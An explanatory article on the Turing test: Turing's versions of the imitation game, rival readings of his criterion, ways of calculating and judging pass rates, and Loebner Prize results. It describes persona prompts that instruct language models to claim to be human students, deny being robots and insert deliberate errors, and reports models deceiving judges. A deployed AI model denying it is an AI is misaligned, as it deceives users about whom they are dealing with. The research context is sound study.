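# The Turing test as a measure of AI capability: how pass rates are defined, reported and interpreted

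## The imitation game and the tests built on it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with one or two hidden partners, then says whether each is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing published the test in 1950 as "the imitation game". People have since run it as a public contest, a laboratory experiment and an online game, and every few years someone announces that a machine has passed.

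Such an announcement usually rests on a pass rate, the share of judgements in which the judges took the machine for a human. The number means little unless the reader knows who judged, what instructions each side had, how long they talked and about what. These rules have varied from the start, since Turing described three games within four years. He called the judge the "interrogator", as many papers still do. The person or machine that answers the questions is the witness, a word Turing also used.

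### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think, but soon replaced the question with a game. He argued that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

In its first form, the imitation game has three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and a judge (C) of either sex sits in another. The judge knows the two witnesses only as X and Y and must decide, by questioning them, which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge. If asked about the length of his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though this helps her less than one might expect, because the man can also claim to be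 the woman. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter (a typewriter that sends text down a wire), so that the judge can't identify the witnesses by voice.

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he replaced the question of whether machines can think with this one.

Read literally, that sentence sets a scoring rule under which the machine has to cause as many mistakes as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. If judges go wrong in 30 of 100 man-woman games, the machine's target is also 30 mistakes in 100. Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), likewise treats the man-woman game as the baseline for the machine's performance. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed that game as a red herring. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According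 To Turing*, sided with Copeland and ran both games to measure the baseline, but most organisers have skipped the man-woman game.

The text is also unclear about whom the machine should imitate. At first the machine replaces the man and competes with a woman, so some scholars conclude that it must impersonate a woman. Eight pages later, Turing has a man play the part of B. Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper argues against the female impersonation, partly because Turing said in 1952 that the machine should pretend to be a man, and partly because in 1951 he had spoken of imitating a brain without mentioning sex. In later trials, the machine has mostly had to pass as a person of some kind.

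Turing let the judge ask about almost any field of human endeavour but not demand practical demonstrations, so a witness could boast of its strength without proving it. His sample answers show how much pretence he expected. Asked for a sonnet, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about half a minute and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

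Turing admitted that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is too slow and inaccurate, and a computer might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, so a machine's failure proves little about whether it can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that a machine that can hold its own in such a conversation gives us good grounds to credit it with intelligence like ours, but that there may well be intelligent things that cannot do so.

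### Five minutes and 70 per cent

Later in the paper, in its most quoted sentence, Turing wrote that he believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. Judges would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Copeland notes that several commentators misread this as a prediction that machines would deceive the judge 70 per cent of the time.

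Readers disagree about whether Turing's forecast is also the pass mark. The entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies three scoring rules: some accounts use the forecast as the standard, some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, and some return to the comparison with the man-woman game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the time as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. Temtsin and colleagues say that using the forecast as a scoring protocol is a misinterpretation.

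The wording supports the second camp, who read the sentence as only a forecast. It begins "I believe" and specifies a storage capacity, which nobody treats as a condition for passing. In the same passage, Turing also predicts how educated people will talk about machines at the end of the century. Two years later, the mathematician Max Newman asked him how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing answered at least 100 years. If he had regarded a 30 per cent error rate after five minutes as success, and expected it by about 2000, he would hardly have given that answer unless he had changed his mind in between.

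Still, the figures stuck because anyone who wants to run the test needs a threshold and a time limit, and Turing gave no others. He never said whether a game should have a time limit, how long it should last, or how many games a machine must play before anyone draws a conclusion.

### The chess players and the radio jury

Turing described the earliest version, which was limited to chess, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A rather poor player had to work out whether the opponent was another human player or a "paper machine", a person who followed written rules with pencil and paper, doing by hand what a programmed computer would do. Turing said that the player might find it quite hard to tell, and that he had done a less tidy experiment of this sort. The chess version would now count as a domain-limited test, one whose organisers restrict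 the subject or task in advance, because the player could judge the opponent only by their chess.

Turing described his last version of the test in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, broadcast that January. A jury replaces the single judge and questions one hidden witness at a time. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, though Turing gave no number. He added that the jurors "should not be expert about machines".

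Braithwaite asked whether the questions had to be sums or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast. Turing replied that jurors could ask anything, and could also make statements, such as accusing the witness of pretending to be a man. The machine could use tricks such as waiting before it answered or making spelling mistakes. Because a juror who never wanted to look foolish could say "machine" every time, Turing proposed that each jury judge repeatedly and sometimes face a real man.

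### The forms in use now

Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, judges that what people now call the Turing test has "at best loose ties" to the tests Turing posed. Modern trials come in a few basic forms.

In a three-party test, the judge questions one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. This is Turing's 1950 arrangement without the man-woman comparison. The judge knows that exactly one of the two is a machine and only has to decide which seems more human, so guessing at random is right half the time.

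In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and decides whether it is human or machine. The 1952 jury worked this way, and Turing also mentions the form in his 1950 paper, where he compares the game without player B to an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has merely memorised it. With no second witness for comparison, the judge must rely on a private idea of how people write, and any bias towards one answer directly affects the result. Copeland thinks this hurts machines, since jurors determined not to be fooled by a program tend to call real people machines as well. Temtsin and colleagues mention an opposite bias, the human habit of attributing a mind to anything that talks, which they think the three-party form limits. Which bias is stronger presumably depends on the judges, so a two-party pass rate needs to be reported with a human baseline,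 the rate at which the same judges called real humans human.

In a transcript test, the judge reads a finished conversation or another piece of text and cannot follow up on a suspicious answer. The evidence therefore depends on the questions someone else asked. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 1972 with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. They gave transcripts to physicians, who found it difficult to tell whether a person or the program had been talking.

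Finally, the judge can be a machine, as in the CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to check that a visitor is a person. The "T" in the name stands for Turing. Using software as the judge changes what the test measures, because a program may detect patterns that no human would notice and miss things that any human would find odd.

### From ELIZA to language models

The machines have changed even more than the rules. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed and repeating the user's own words, often as a question. If a user typed that they were unhappy about their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. ELIZA had no knowledge of any subject, yet some users believed they were talking to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that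 fooling these users falls well short of passing Turing's test, in which the judge knows that a machine is present and is trying to identify it. Researchers still include ELIZA in trials with modern systems, which gives them some idea of how easily their judges can be fooled.

The modern systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely fragment and adding it to the text. Unlike ELIZA's answers, its answers are not scripted in advance. Developers usually train the model further to be a helpful assistant, which makes it easier to identify in an imitation game because few strangers are as polite or well informed.

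A model's replies in the test depend on its prompt, the text it receives before and during the conversation. A persona prompt gives the model a human character and a writing style to adopt. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, that it was a human student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They instructed it to choose a gender-neutral name, answer in no more than two sentences, deny being a robot if asked, and make frequent grammatical errors. They also asked for a delay before each answer, much like the pause Turing's imaginary witness took over an addition problem. Such a trial therefore tests a model together with its prompt, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

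### What Turing meant success to show

Turing called the game a criterion for thinking but never fully explained how the two are related. Interpreters have proposed three explanations.

According to Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, readers "routinely" understand the test as behaviourist. On this view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinking being does, so a machine that behaves the right way in conversation thinks, whatever goes on inside it. Hodges went further and called the test an operational definition, one that explains a word by giving a procedure for applying it. Calling it a definition is hard to defend, because Turing said on air, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", a remark the philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites in IEEE Spectrum's article on the broadcasts, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A behaviourist can still make the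 weaker claim that the right behaviour is enough for thinking, even if it isn't what the word means.

The philosopher James Moor proposed an inductive reading of the test in 1976. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, a good performance is evidence that the machine's workings mimic, or in some versions reproduce, whatever in a human brain makes a person think. This evidence can be weak or strong, and later findings can outweigh it. A long conversation on many subjects would count for more than a short one about the weather. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Moor's reading leaves out half of what interested Turing, who wrote about the nature of intelligence as well as its signs.

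Proudfoot's own proposal starts from the last section of Turing's 1948 report, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that when we call something intelligent, our own "state of mind and training" matter as much as the thing itself, and that we lose the temptation to see intelligence once we can explain and predict the behaviour. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, concludes that Turing took intelligence to be response-dependent, as some philosophers take colour or beauty to be, so that the reaction of a normal observer is part of what the concept means. In her formulation, a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that are only logically possible, such as one with every conceivable conversation stored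 in advance.

Proudfoot argues that this explains features of the game that look odd on a behaviourist reading. If Turing only wanted to examine the machine's behaviour, he could have set it a list of problems, with no hidden human and no deception. Instead he asked how often the judge goes wrong. It would also explain why the jurors know nothing about machines. On the inductive reading, an expert judge is an asset because experts ask harder questions and gather better evidence, but on Proudfoot's reading the expert's response is not the one that counts.

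## How a pass rate is calculated and what counts as a pass

A Turing test produces a list of verdicts. Deciding whether the machine passed requires a way of summarising those verdicts and a figure the machine must reach. Published trials differ on both, so the same verdicts can count as a pass under one set of rules and a fail under another.

### Counting wins

In a three-party test the usual measure is the win rate. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, define it as the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human:

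*win rate = games in which the judge picks the machine ÷ all games*

The judge has to pick one of the two witnesses as the human, so the machine wins whenever the judge is wrong, and the judges' accuracy is 100 per cent minus the machine's win rate. The win rate will be about 50 per cent if judges toss a coin, or if they always pick the witness on the left and the machine is on the left half the time.

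If a machine wins 36 of 100 games, its win rate is 36 per cent and the judges were right 64 per cent of the time. This result is a pass under some of the thresholds below and a clear failure under others.

In a two-party test, researchers count how often the judges call each kind of witness human:

*share judged human = games in which the judge says "human" ÷ all games with that kind of witness*

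The share of games in which judges decide that a real person is human is the human baseline. The same share for machines is called the "success rate" in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) and the "pass rate" in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2024). Because judges meet people and machines in separate games, the two shares need not add up to 100 per cent. Both can reach 90 per cent if the judges are trusting, or fall to 20 per cent if they are suspicious.

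If a judge answers "human" every time without reading the messages, every machine that judge assesses has a pass rate of 100 per cent, including one that sends blank messages. Real people would also be judged human 100 per cent of the time, so every machine would match the human baseline.

A machine can be judged human more than half the time and still be judged human less often than real people are. If the judges in a two-party test call the machine human 54 per cent of the time and real people human 67 per cent of the time, a press release could truthfully say that the machine fooled its judges more often than not. But a machine that the judges treated like a person would have scored 67 per cent, 13 points higher. If half the witnesses are human, the judges are right in 56.5 per cent of games, which is better than chance.

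GPT-4 and the human witnesses got exactly these two figures in the 2024 trial. GPT-4's rate was not significantly different from 50 per cent, so luck alone could easily explain the gap, but it was significantly below the human rate. The title *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* fits the comparison with 50 per cent but is hard to reconcile with the comparison with people.

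### Separating skill from bias

Several measures combine the two shares so that a judge's general leaning towards "human" or "machine" has less effect. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, average the two kinds of correct answer and call the result imitation detectability:

*imitation detectability = (share of humans called human + share of machines called machine) ÷ 2*

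In the example, the judges correctly identify 67 per cent of the humans and 46 per cent of the machines, so detectability is (0.67 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.565. The judge who always says "human" gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is chance. Zhang and colleagues give the range as 0.5 for a good imitator to 1.0 for a poor one, but the figure can fall below 0.5. If judges call 60 per cent of humans and 70 per cent of machines human, it is 0.45.

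The identification ratio comes from sociology, where researchers use imitation games to study whether members of one group can pass as members of another. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, applied it to a language model:

*identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)*

The judges' ratio runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. If there are no undecided verdicts, it equals 1 minus twice the machine's win rate, so the ratio is 0.28 for a machine with 36 wins in 100.

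Segersven and Henttonen asked their judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 and counted every verdict with a rating of 1 as undecided. This is reasonable if those verdicts are pure guesses, because guesses don't change the ratio on average. For example, 100 verdicts with 50 correct, 30 incorrect and 20 undecided give a ratio of (50 − 30)/100, or 0.20. If the 20 undecided verdicts were guesses, about 10 would be correct, and counting them would give 60 correct and 40 incorrect, which is again a ratio of 0.20. But people who say they are unsure are sometimes right more than half the time. Counting their verdicts as undecided then lowers the ratio and makes the machine look better than it was.

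Psychologists have a more general tool in signal detection theory, which treats a judge's skill and a judge's bias as two separate quantities. The skill is called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and the bias is called the criterion, or c. If a hit means calling a real person human and a false alarm means calling a machine human, the formulas are:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

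*c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2*

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. In the example, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.54) is 0.10, so d′ is about 0.34. A d′ of 0 means the judges could not tell people from machines, while an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69 per cent of the time. The criterion is about −0.27, and the negative value means the judges leaned towards answering "human".

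One can work out from both numbers that unbiased judges of the same skill would have called the machine human about 43 per cent of the time and real people human about 57 per cent of the time. The machine in the example got over 50 per cent only because its judges were inclined to say "human" to everybody.

The z-score of a rate of 0 or 100 per cent is not finite, and judges who play only a few games often get everything right or everything wrong. In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen therefore added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of games used to calculate the hit rate, and did the same for false alarms. They counted a correctly identified machine as a hit, which leaves d′ the same. A judge who identifies all five machines then has a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92 per cent.

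Sensitivity (d′) can also be calculated when the judge chooses between two witnesses or two texts. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges one human text and one machine text in succession. The criterion in this design measures how far a judge favours the first or the second text, and GPT-4 strongly favoured the first when it acted as the judge. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone, so the same skill produces a difference in z-scores √2 times as large. Statisticians usually divide by √2 to compensate. Anyone comparing d′ values from two-party and three-party tests needs to know whether the researchers did this.

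### Rival pass lines

The lowest pass threshold in common use is 30 per cent, which comes from Turing's forecast about five minutes of questioning. Warwick and Shah relied on it when they argued that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had reached Turing's threshold in 2014. The machine that won 36 of 100 games scored above 30 per cent, but its true win rate (the rate it would settle at if it kept playing indefinitely) could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 46 per cent, so it may be below the threshold.

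The best argument for the 30 per cent threshold is that the number comes from Turing. But judges who are right 70 per cent of the time can tell the two witnesses apart to some degree. Very weak programs can also come close to it. In Jones and Bergen's 2026 trial, ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against one group of judges, and two more wins would have taken it over 30 per cent.

Turing set no number for his radio jury, but the format suggests a majority rule, under which the machine passes if at least half the jurors call it human. Half is easy to explain to the public, and Jones and Bergen described 50 per cent in 2023 as the more conventional benchmark. In a two-party test, though, whether the machine reaches 50 per cent depends partly on how trusting the jurors are, a fault already described. Small juries add to the problem, because a machine that convinces each juror with a probability of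 40 per cent will still convince at least five jurors out of ten in about 37 per cent of sittings.

In a three-party test, 50 per cent has a clearer meaning because it is the score expected when judges cannot tell the witnesses apart. Many researchers therefore test whether the result differs from chance. Segersven and Henttonen said in advance that their model would pass if the identification ratio did not differ significantly from 0. In their 2026 trial, Jones and Bergen tested whether the win rate was significantly below 50 per cent. The machine with 36 wins fails by both criteria, since judges guessing at random would produce a result at least that far from 50 less than once in a hundred trials.

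The two versions can give different results when a machine wins more than half its games. With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games in the 2026 trial, so reversing the judges' verdicts would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this might suggest the machine was distinguishable from a human. They reply that some people would also beat others in a contest between two humans, because people differ in how well they match a judge's idea of a human. That seems a fair defence of a rule that only counts scores below 50 per cent as failures. A pass like GPT-4.5's under this rule shows that the machine deceived the judges, but its writing may still differ from human writing in ways a better judge could use.

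For two-party tests, the natural counterpart is to require that the machine be judged human at least as often as the human participants are. In the worked example, the machine would need 67 per cent. Jones and Bergen called this a more stringent test in 2023, and none of the models they tested met it. Its advantage is that an interrogator's tendency to answer "human" or "machine" affects both the machine's pass rate and the human baseline.

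They also objected that the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. The human baseline also falls as machines improve, because judges begin to suspect everybody and call more real people machines. A model could therefore catch up with the baseline partly because the baseline had fallen. Some human witnesses in the 2023 trial also pretended to be AI for fun, which lowers the baseline for a reason unrelated to the machine.

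Another possible pass mark is the man-woman baseline that Temtsin and colleagues measured, which is how often a man convinces judges that he is the woman. This comparison is fairer to the machine because the man also has to deceive, and it replaces an arbitrary percentage with a measured one. If men fooled the judges in 30 of 100 games, a machine that fooled them in 36 of 100 would pass.

But suppose the men are bad at pretending to be women and fool the judges in only 15 of 100 games. The machine's target drops to 15, so it can pass even if judges identify it 85 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen's 2023 paper mentions a different worry about versions in which man and machine both pretend to be women: a judge who does not know that a witness may be a machine will probably question less adversarially. Both error rates are also estimates. If judges make 36 errors in 100 games with the machine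 and 30 in 100 with the men, the results are compatible with a true difference from 7 points in the men's favour to 19 points in the machine's.

### Absolute and relative criteria

A dispute in the journal *Minds and Machines* concerned whether a pass should be all or nothing. Restrepo Echavarría tested ChatGPT-4 in ten three-party tests, and the judges identified it correctly in nine. He held that a machine passes only if judges cannot reliably tell it from the human, which means they have a 50 per cent chance of identifying it correctly, and that Turing's 30 per cent figure was only a prediction. He therefore concluded that ChatGPT-4 had failed. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputed both the criterion and the conclusion.

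Giunti distinguishes an absolute criterion, which defines the best performance a machine can achieve, from a relative one, which measures how close a machine comes to that best performance. A machine meets the absolute criterion when judges call it human exactly as often as they call the person human. In a three-party test, this is the same as the 50 per cent rule. If the judge picks the machine as the human in a share *w* of games, the judge picks the person in the remaining 1 − *w*, and the two shares are equal only when *w* is one half. In a two-party test, the two shares can be equal at any level, so the machine's share is compared with the person's instead of with 50 per cent.

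For the relative criterion, Giunti divides the machine's score by the score it would need for parity. A win rate of 30 per cent in a three-party test gives 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Giunti considers this a sufficient "degree of humanness" and therefore a defence of Turing's number. If judges call a machine human 50 per cent of the time and the human baseline is 75 per cent, the machine scores 50 ÷ 75 = 0.67. Likewise, the machine with 36 wins scores 0.72, and the machine in the two-party example scores 0.81.

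Giunti's objection to the Eugene Goostman result rests on the same reasoning. The judges at that event talked to a person and a machine together, but they could give a separate verdict on each, and the two verdicts did not have to be opposites. The maximum was therefore no longer 50 per cent, so 30 per cent could not be counted as 0.6 of the maximum.

Giunti is right that a single threshold discards information, and the explanation of why 50 per cent means different things in the two formats is the most useful part of the exchange. The ratio of machine to human pass rates is less convincing. Only Turing's forecast supports treating 0.6 as sufficient, and ELIZA, which won 23 per cent of its games in the 2026 trial, would score 0.46, which makes it sound almost half human. The ratio also mixes the machine's skill with the judges' bias towards answering "human". A machine with a 10 per cent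 pass rate against a human baseline of 20 per cent scores 0.5, as does one with 45 per cent against a baseline of 90. But d′ is about 0.44 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so the second machine is far easier to detect.

The statistical dispute concerned the nine correct identifications in ten. If judges are guessing, the probability of exactly nine is 10 in 1,024, or just under 1 per cent. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that the probability of ChatGPT-4 passing was below 1 per cent. Giunti points out that this inference is invalid, because the calculation gives the probability of the result if the machine is indistinguishable from a person, not the probability that the machine is indistinguishable given the result.

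A proper test must also add the probabilities of the other outcomes that are at least as extreme, namely ten correct, one correct and none correct. The total is 22 in 1,024, or 2.1 per cent. This is significant at the 5 per cent level that most social scientists use, but not at the 1 per cent level, which Giunti adopted from Restrepo Echavarría's own argument.

The ten games are evidence against ChatGPT-4, at least with the prompt it was given, but they give little indication of how badly it did. Giunti calculates that the result is consistent with any true win rate from 0 to 44 per cent, or from 0 (total failure) to 0.88 on the relative scale.

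### Why "no different from chance" is weak evidence

Ten games were enough to cast doubt on a machine that lost nine of them, but they would be far too few to establish that a machine had passed. Suppose a machine wins 9 of 20 three-party games. Its 45 per cent win rate is not significantly different from 50 per cent, so it passes under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen used. But the 95 per cent interval, the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 26 to 66 per cent. The judges could therefore be identifying the machine about three times out of four, or choosing it over the real person almost two times out of three.

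This rule also makes small trials easier to pass. A machine with a true win rate of only 30 per cent would pass about 58 per cent of 20-game trials because the result would not be statistically significant. With five games, it could not fail under the usual two-sided test. Even if it lost all five, random guessing would produce five losses or five wins in 1 trial out of 16, which is above the 5 per cent threshold.

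Claiming a pass seems to require proof that there is no difference between the machine and a human, and a critic can always answer that the researchers did not look hard enough. Jones and Bergen traced this problem to a 1995 paper by Hayes and Ford. In the Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen, for example, 36 judges produced a mean identification ratio of 0.03, very close to chance, but the published spread of scores implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge gave a definite answer, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that the judges were right 68 per cent of the time.

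### How to make a pass more convincing

Researchers can use a power calculation to decide how many games to run. They choose the smallest difference from a 50 per cent win rate that they want to be able to detect, then calculate how many games would give them a good chance of detecting it, usually 80 per cent. They need about 47 games if the machine's true win rate is 30 per cent, about 194 if it is 40 per cent, and nearly 800 if it is 45 per cent. Trials with a few dozen games can therefore detect bad imitators but provide little information about good ones.

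An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the researchers state how far from 50 per cent a win rate can be and still count as practically the same, for instance 10 points either way. The machine then passes only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely between 40 and 60 per cent. A machine with a true win rate of 50 per cent would need about 214 games for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A small trial therefore makes a pass less likely, which is appropriate if the claim is that nobody can tell the difference. However, someone has to choose the margin, and 10 points is already generous, since judges who are right 59 per cent of the time have some ability to identify the machine.

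In the published results of the 2026 trial, Meta's Llama 3.1 with a persona prompt won 49 of 108 games (45 per cent) against undergraduate judges. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass because it was not significantly below chance. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 38 to 53 per cent, so the same result would fail an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The model also won 65 per cent of its games against judges recruited online, which is stronger evidence that it can deceive people.

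Jones and Bergen addressed the null-result problem by including a weak control program, ELIZA. If judges can't recognise ELIZA either, they may be guessing or not paying attention, and a 50 per cent score for a better machine means nothing. The control would also expose a judge who always says "human", which the human baseline cannot do. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below chance in both groups of judges, so they were not just guessing.

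Detecting a weak control such as ELIZA shows that the judges can spot a large difference, but not that they would notice a small one. About 25 games give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a program that wins 23 per cent of the time, as ELIZA did, but only about a 7 per cent chance of detecting a machine with a true win rate of 45 per cent. A control program closer to the tested machine in ability would be more informative.

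Another criterion requires the machine's win rate to be significantly above 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen proposed this in 2023 as the more conservative solution, and GPT-4.5 met it in 2026 with both groups of judges. A significant result above 50 per cent is positive evidence, whereas a null result may only reflect a small sample. The criterion would be too strict for general use, because a machine that imitated people perfectly would have a true win rate of 50 per cent and would nearly always fail.

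Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose the rules after seeing the results. Researchers publish their hypotheses, pass line, sample size and exclusions before they collect data. They should also name the model and prompt, because the best of many can pass by luck. If a team tries 45 prompts for 20 games each, and every prompt has a true win rate of 40 per cent, the chance that at least one wins 12 or more games is about 93 per cent. A team that reported only that prompt would report a win rate of 60 per cent or higher.

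The 2023 trial started with 45 combinations of model, settings and prompt. Its best performer played 855 games, too many for luck to explain much of its score, but Jones and Bergen still called the work exploratory and recommended preregistering the next trial. Preregistration doesn't make up for too small a sample, though. Segersven and Henttonen registered their pass threshold in advance, but this didn't narrow the interval around their result.

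If 20 judges play ten games each, the 200 verdicts are not independent, because a gullible judge may be wrong ten times for the same reason. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between verdicts from the same judge makes the 200 games equivalent to about 71 independent ones. The margin of error around a 50 per cent win rate grows from about 7 percentage points to nearly 12.

Segersven and Henttonen avoided the problem by giving each judge a single score, however many questions they asked, and comparing the average score with 0. Researchers can instead keep all the games and use a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. Either way, recruiting 100 judges for two games each gives better evidence than recruiting 20 judges for ten games each. Human witnesses who appear in several games need the same treatment, because judges can repeatedly mistake one oddly robotic person for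 the machine, and the machine then wins each of those games.

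## Contest results before large language models

The best-known early results came from public contests with ten to thirty judges. That was too few to show that nobody could tell the machine from a person, but people announced passes from 1991 onward.

### The first Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual prize for the most human-like program. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was a referee there, gives the fullest account in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The prize committee, headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, realised that no program of the time had any chance of passing in open conversation, so it gave each witness a single topic and required the judges to stick to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to any other person,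 without "trickery or guile".

The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and planned for six programs and four human witnesses. Some of the rented computers failed, so only two humans took part, and the organisers cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. The average rank alone decided the prize, although the headlines were based on where the judges drew the line.

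On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges classified it as human, while the other five programs together received three such verdicts out of 50. One newspaper reported that a computer had fooled half the panel, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue.

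Five out of ten meets a majority rule. But seven of the ten judges recognised Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, as human. The other three took her for a machine, at least one because they thought no human would know so much about him. Shieber reports no such mistakes about the second human, Lisette Gozo. If there were none, the human baseline would be 17 verdicts out of 20, or 85 per cent.

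The scoring also forced some errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who put Clay among the machines therefore had to put a program among the humans to follow the instructions. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, conceded that this could have happened in two cases.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

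Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win because he had found a loophole. Whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, so a program that changes the subject or talks nonsense still fits that description. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after the program that imitated a paranoid patient. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had already mocked the idea by describing a model of an autistic patient who never replies, which he said would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

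After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. Both tactics broke the rule against trickery.

Shieber also argued that limiting the topic doesn't make the task any easier, just as a machine that multiplies only even numbers is as hard to build as one that multiplies any numbers. Conversation about a single subject still draws on everything else a person knows. The referees also could not say where a subject ended, and debated whether a judge talking about Washington could ask about marmosets in the city's zoo. When a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", nobody was sure whether the question was still about Shakespeare.

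His broader objection was that the prize came too early. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever got highest. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest, and after 25 years the organisers announce that there has been little progress. Epstein had said something similar about the 25 years since ELIZA.

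Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a guaranteed annual award gives people time for long-term work, because there is always another contest and entrants only have to beat each other. He added that research on springs might have had other uses, such as making coaches more comfortable. He also wanted to develop the test, which philosophers had debated for decades without anyone trying it.

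The later history mostly supports Shieber. Chatbots built for the contest kept winning the prize, and the language models that eventually did much better came from unrelated research. But Loebner was right that running the test would raise questions that had not come up in discussions of it, and the marmosets are one example.

### Open conversation and the 50 per cent line

From 1995, the judges could raise any subject. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, whose replies included strong opinions about Bill Clinton. CONVERSE narrowly beat an Australian entry that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island and asking for help online.

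Loebner offered larger prizes for a program that did more than beat its rivals. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program would win a silver medal and $25,000 for fooling half the judges by text, and a gold medal and $100,000 if it could also respond in speech and pictures. In an email that year, Loebner (2001) wrote that he believed Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised. He had also wanted to include robotics, but the committee refused. He announced the audio-visual requirement only after its members had resigned together.

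Until 2003 the judges questioned one hidden witness at a time, according to Shah (2016) in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*. Later contests paired each program with a person, which changed the meaning of a 50 per cent score by making it the score expected by chance.

No program reached the threshold. At the 2008 final, held at the University of Reading, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of its 12 judges, or 25 per cent, but with so few judges the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 53 per cent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students judged nine of the 96 games at that final and published a critical evaluation. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, objected that Floridi's group had drawn false conclusions from insufficient evidence.

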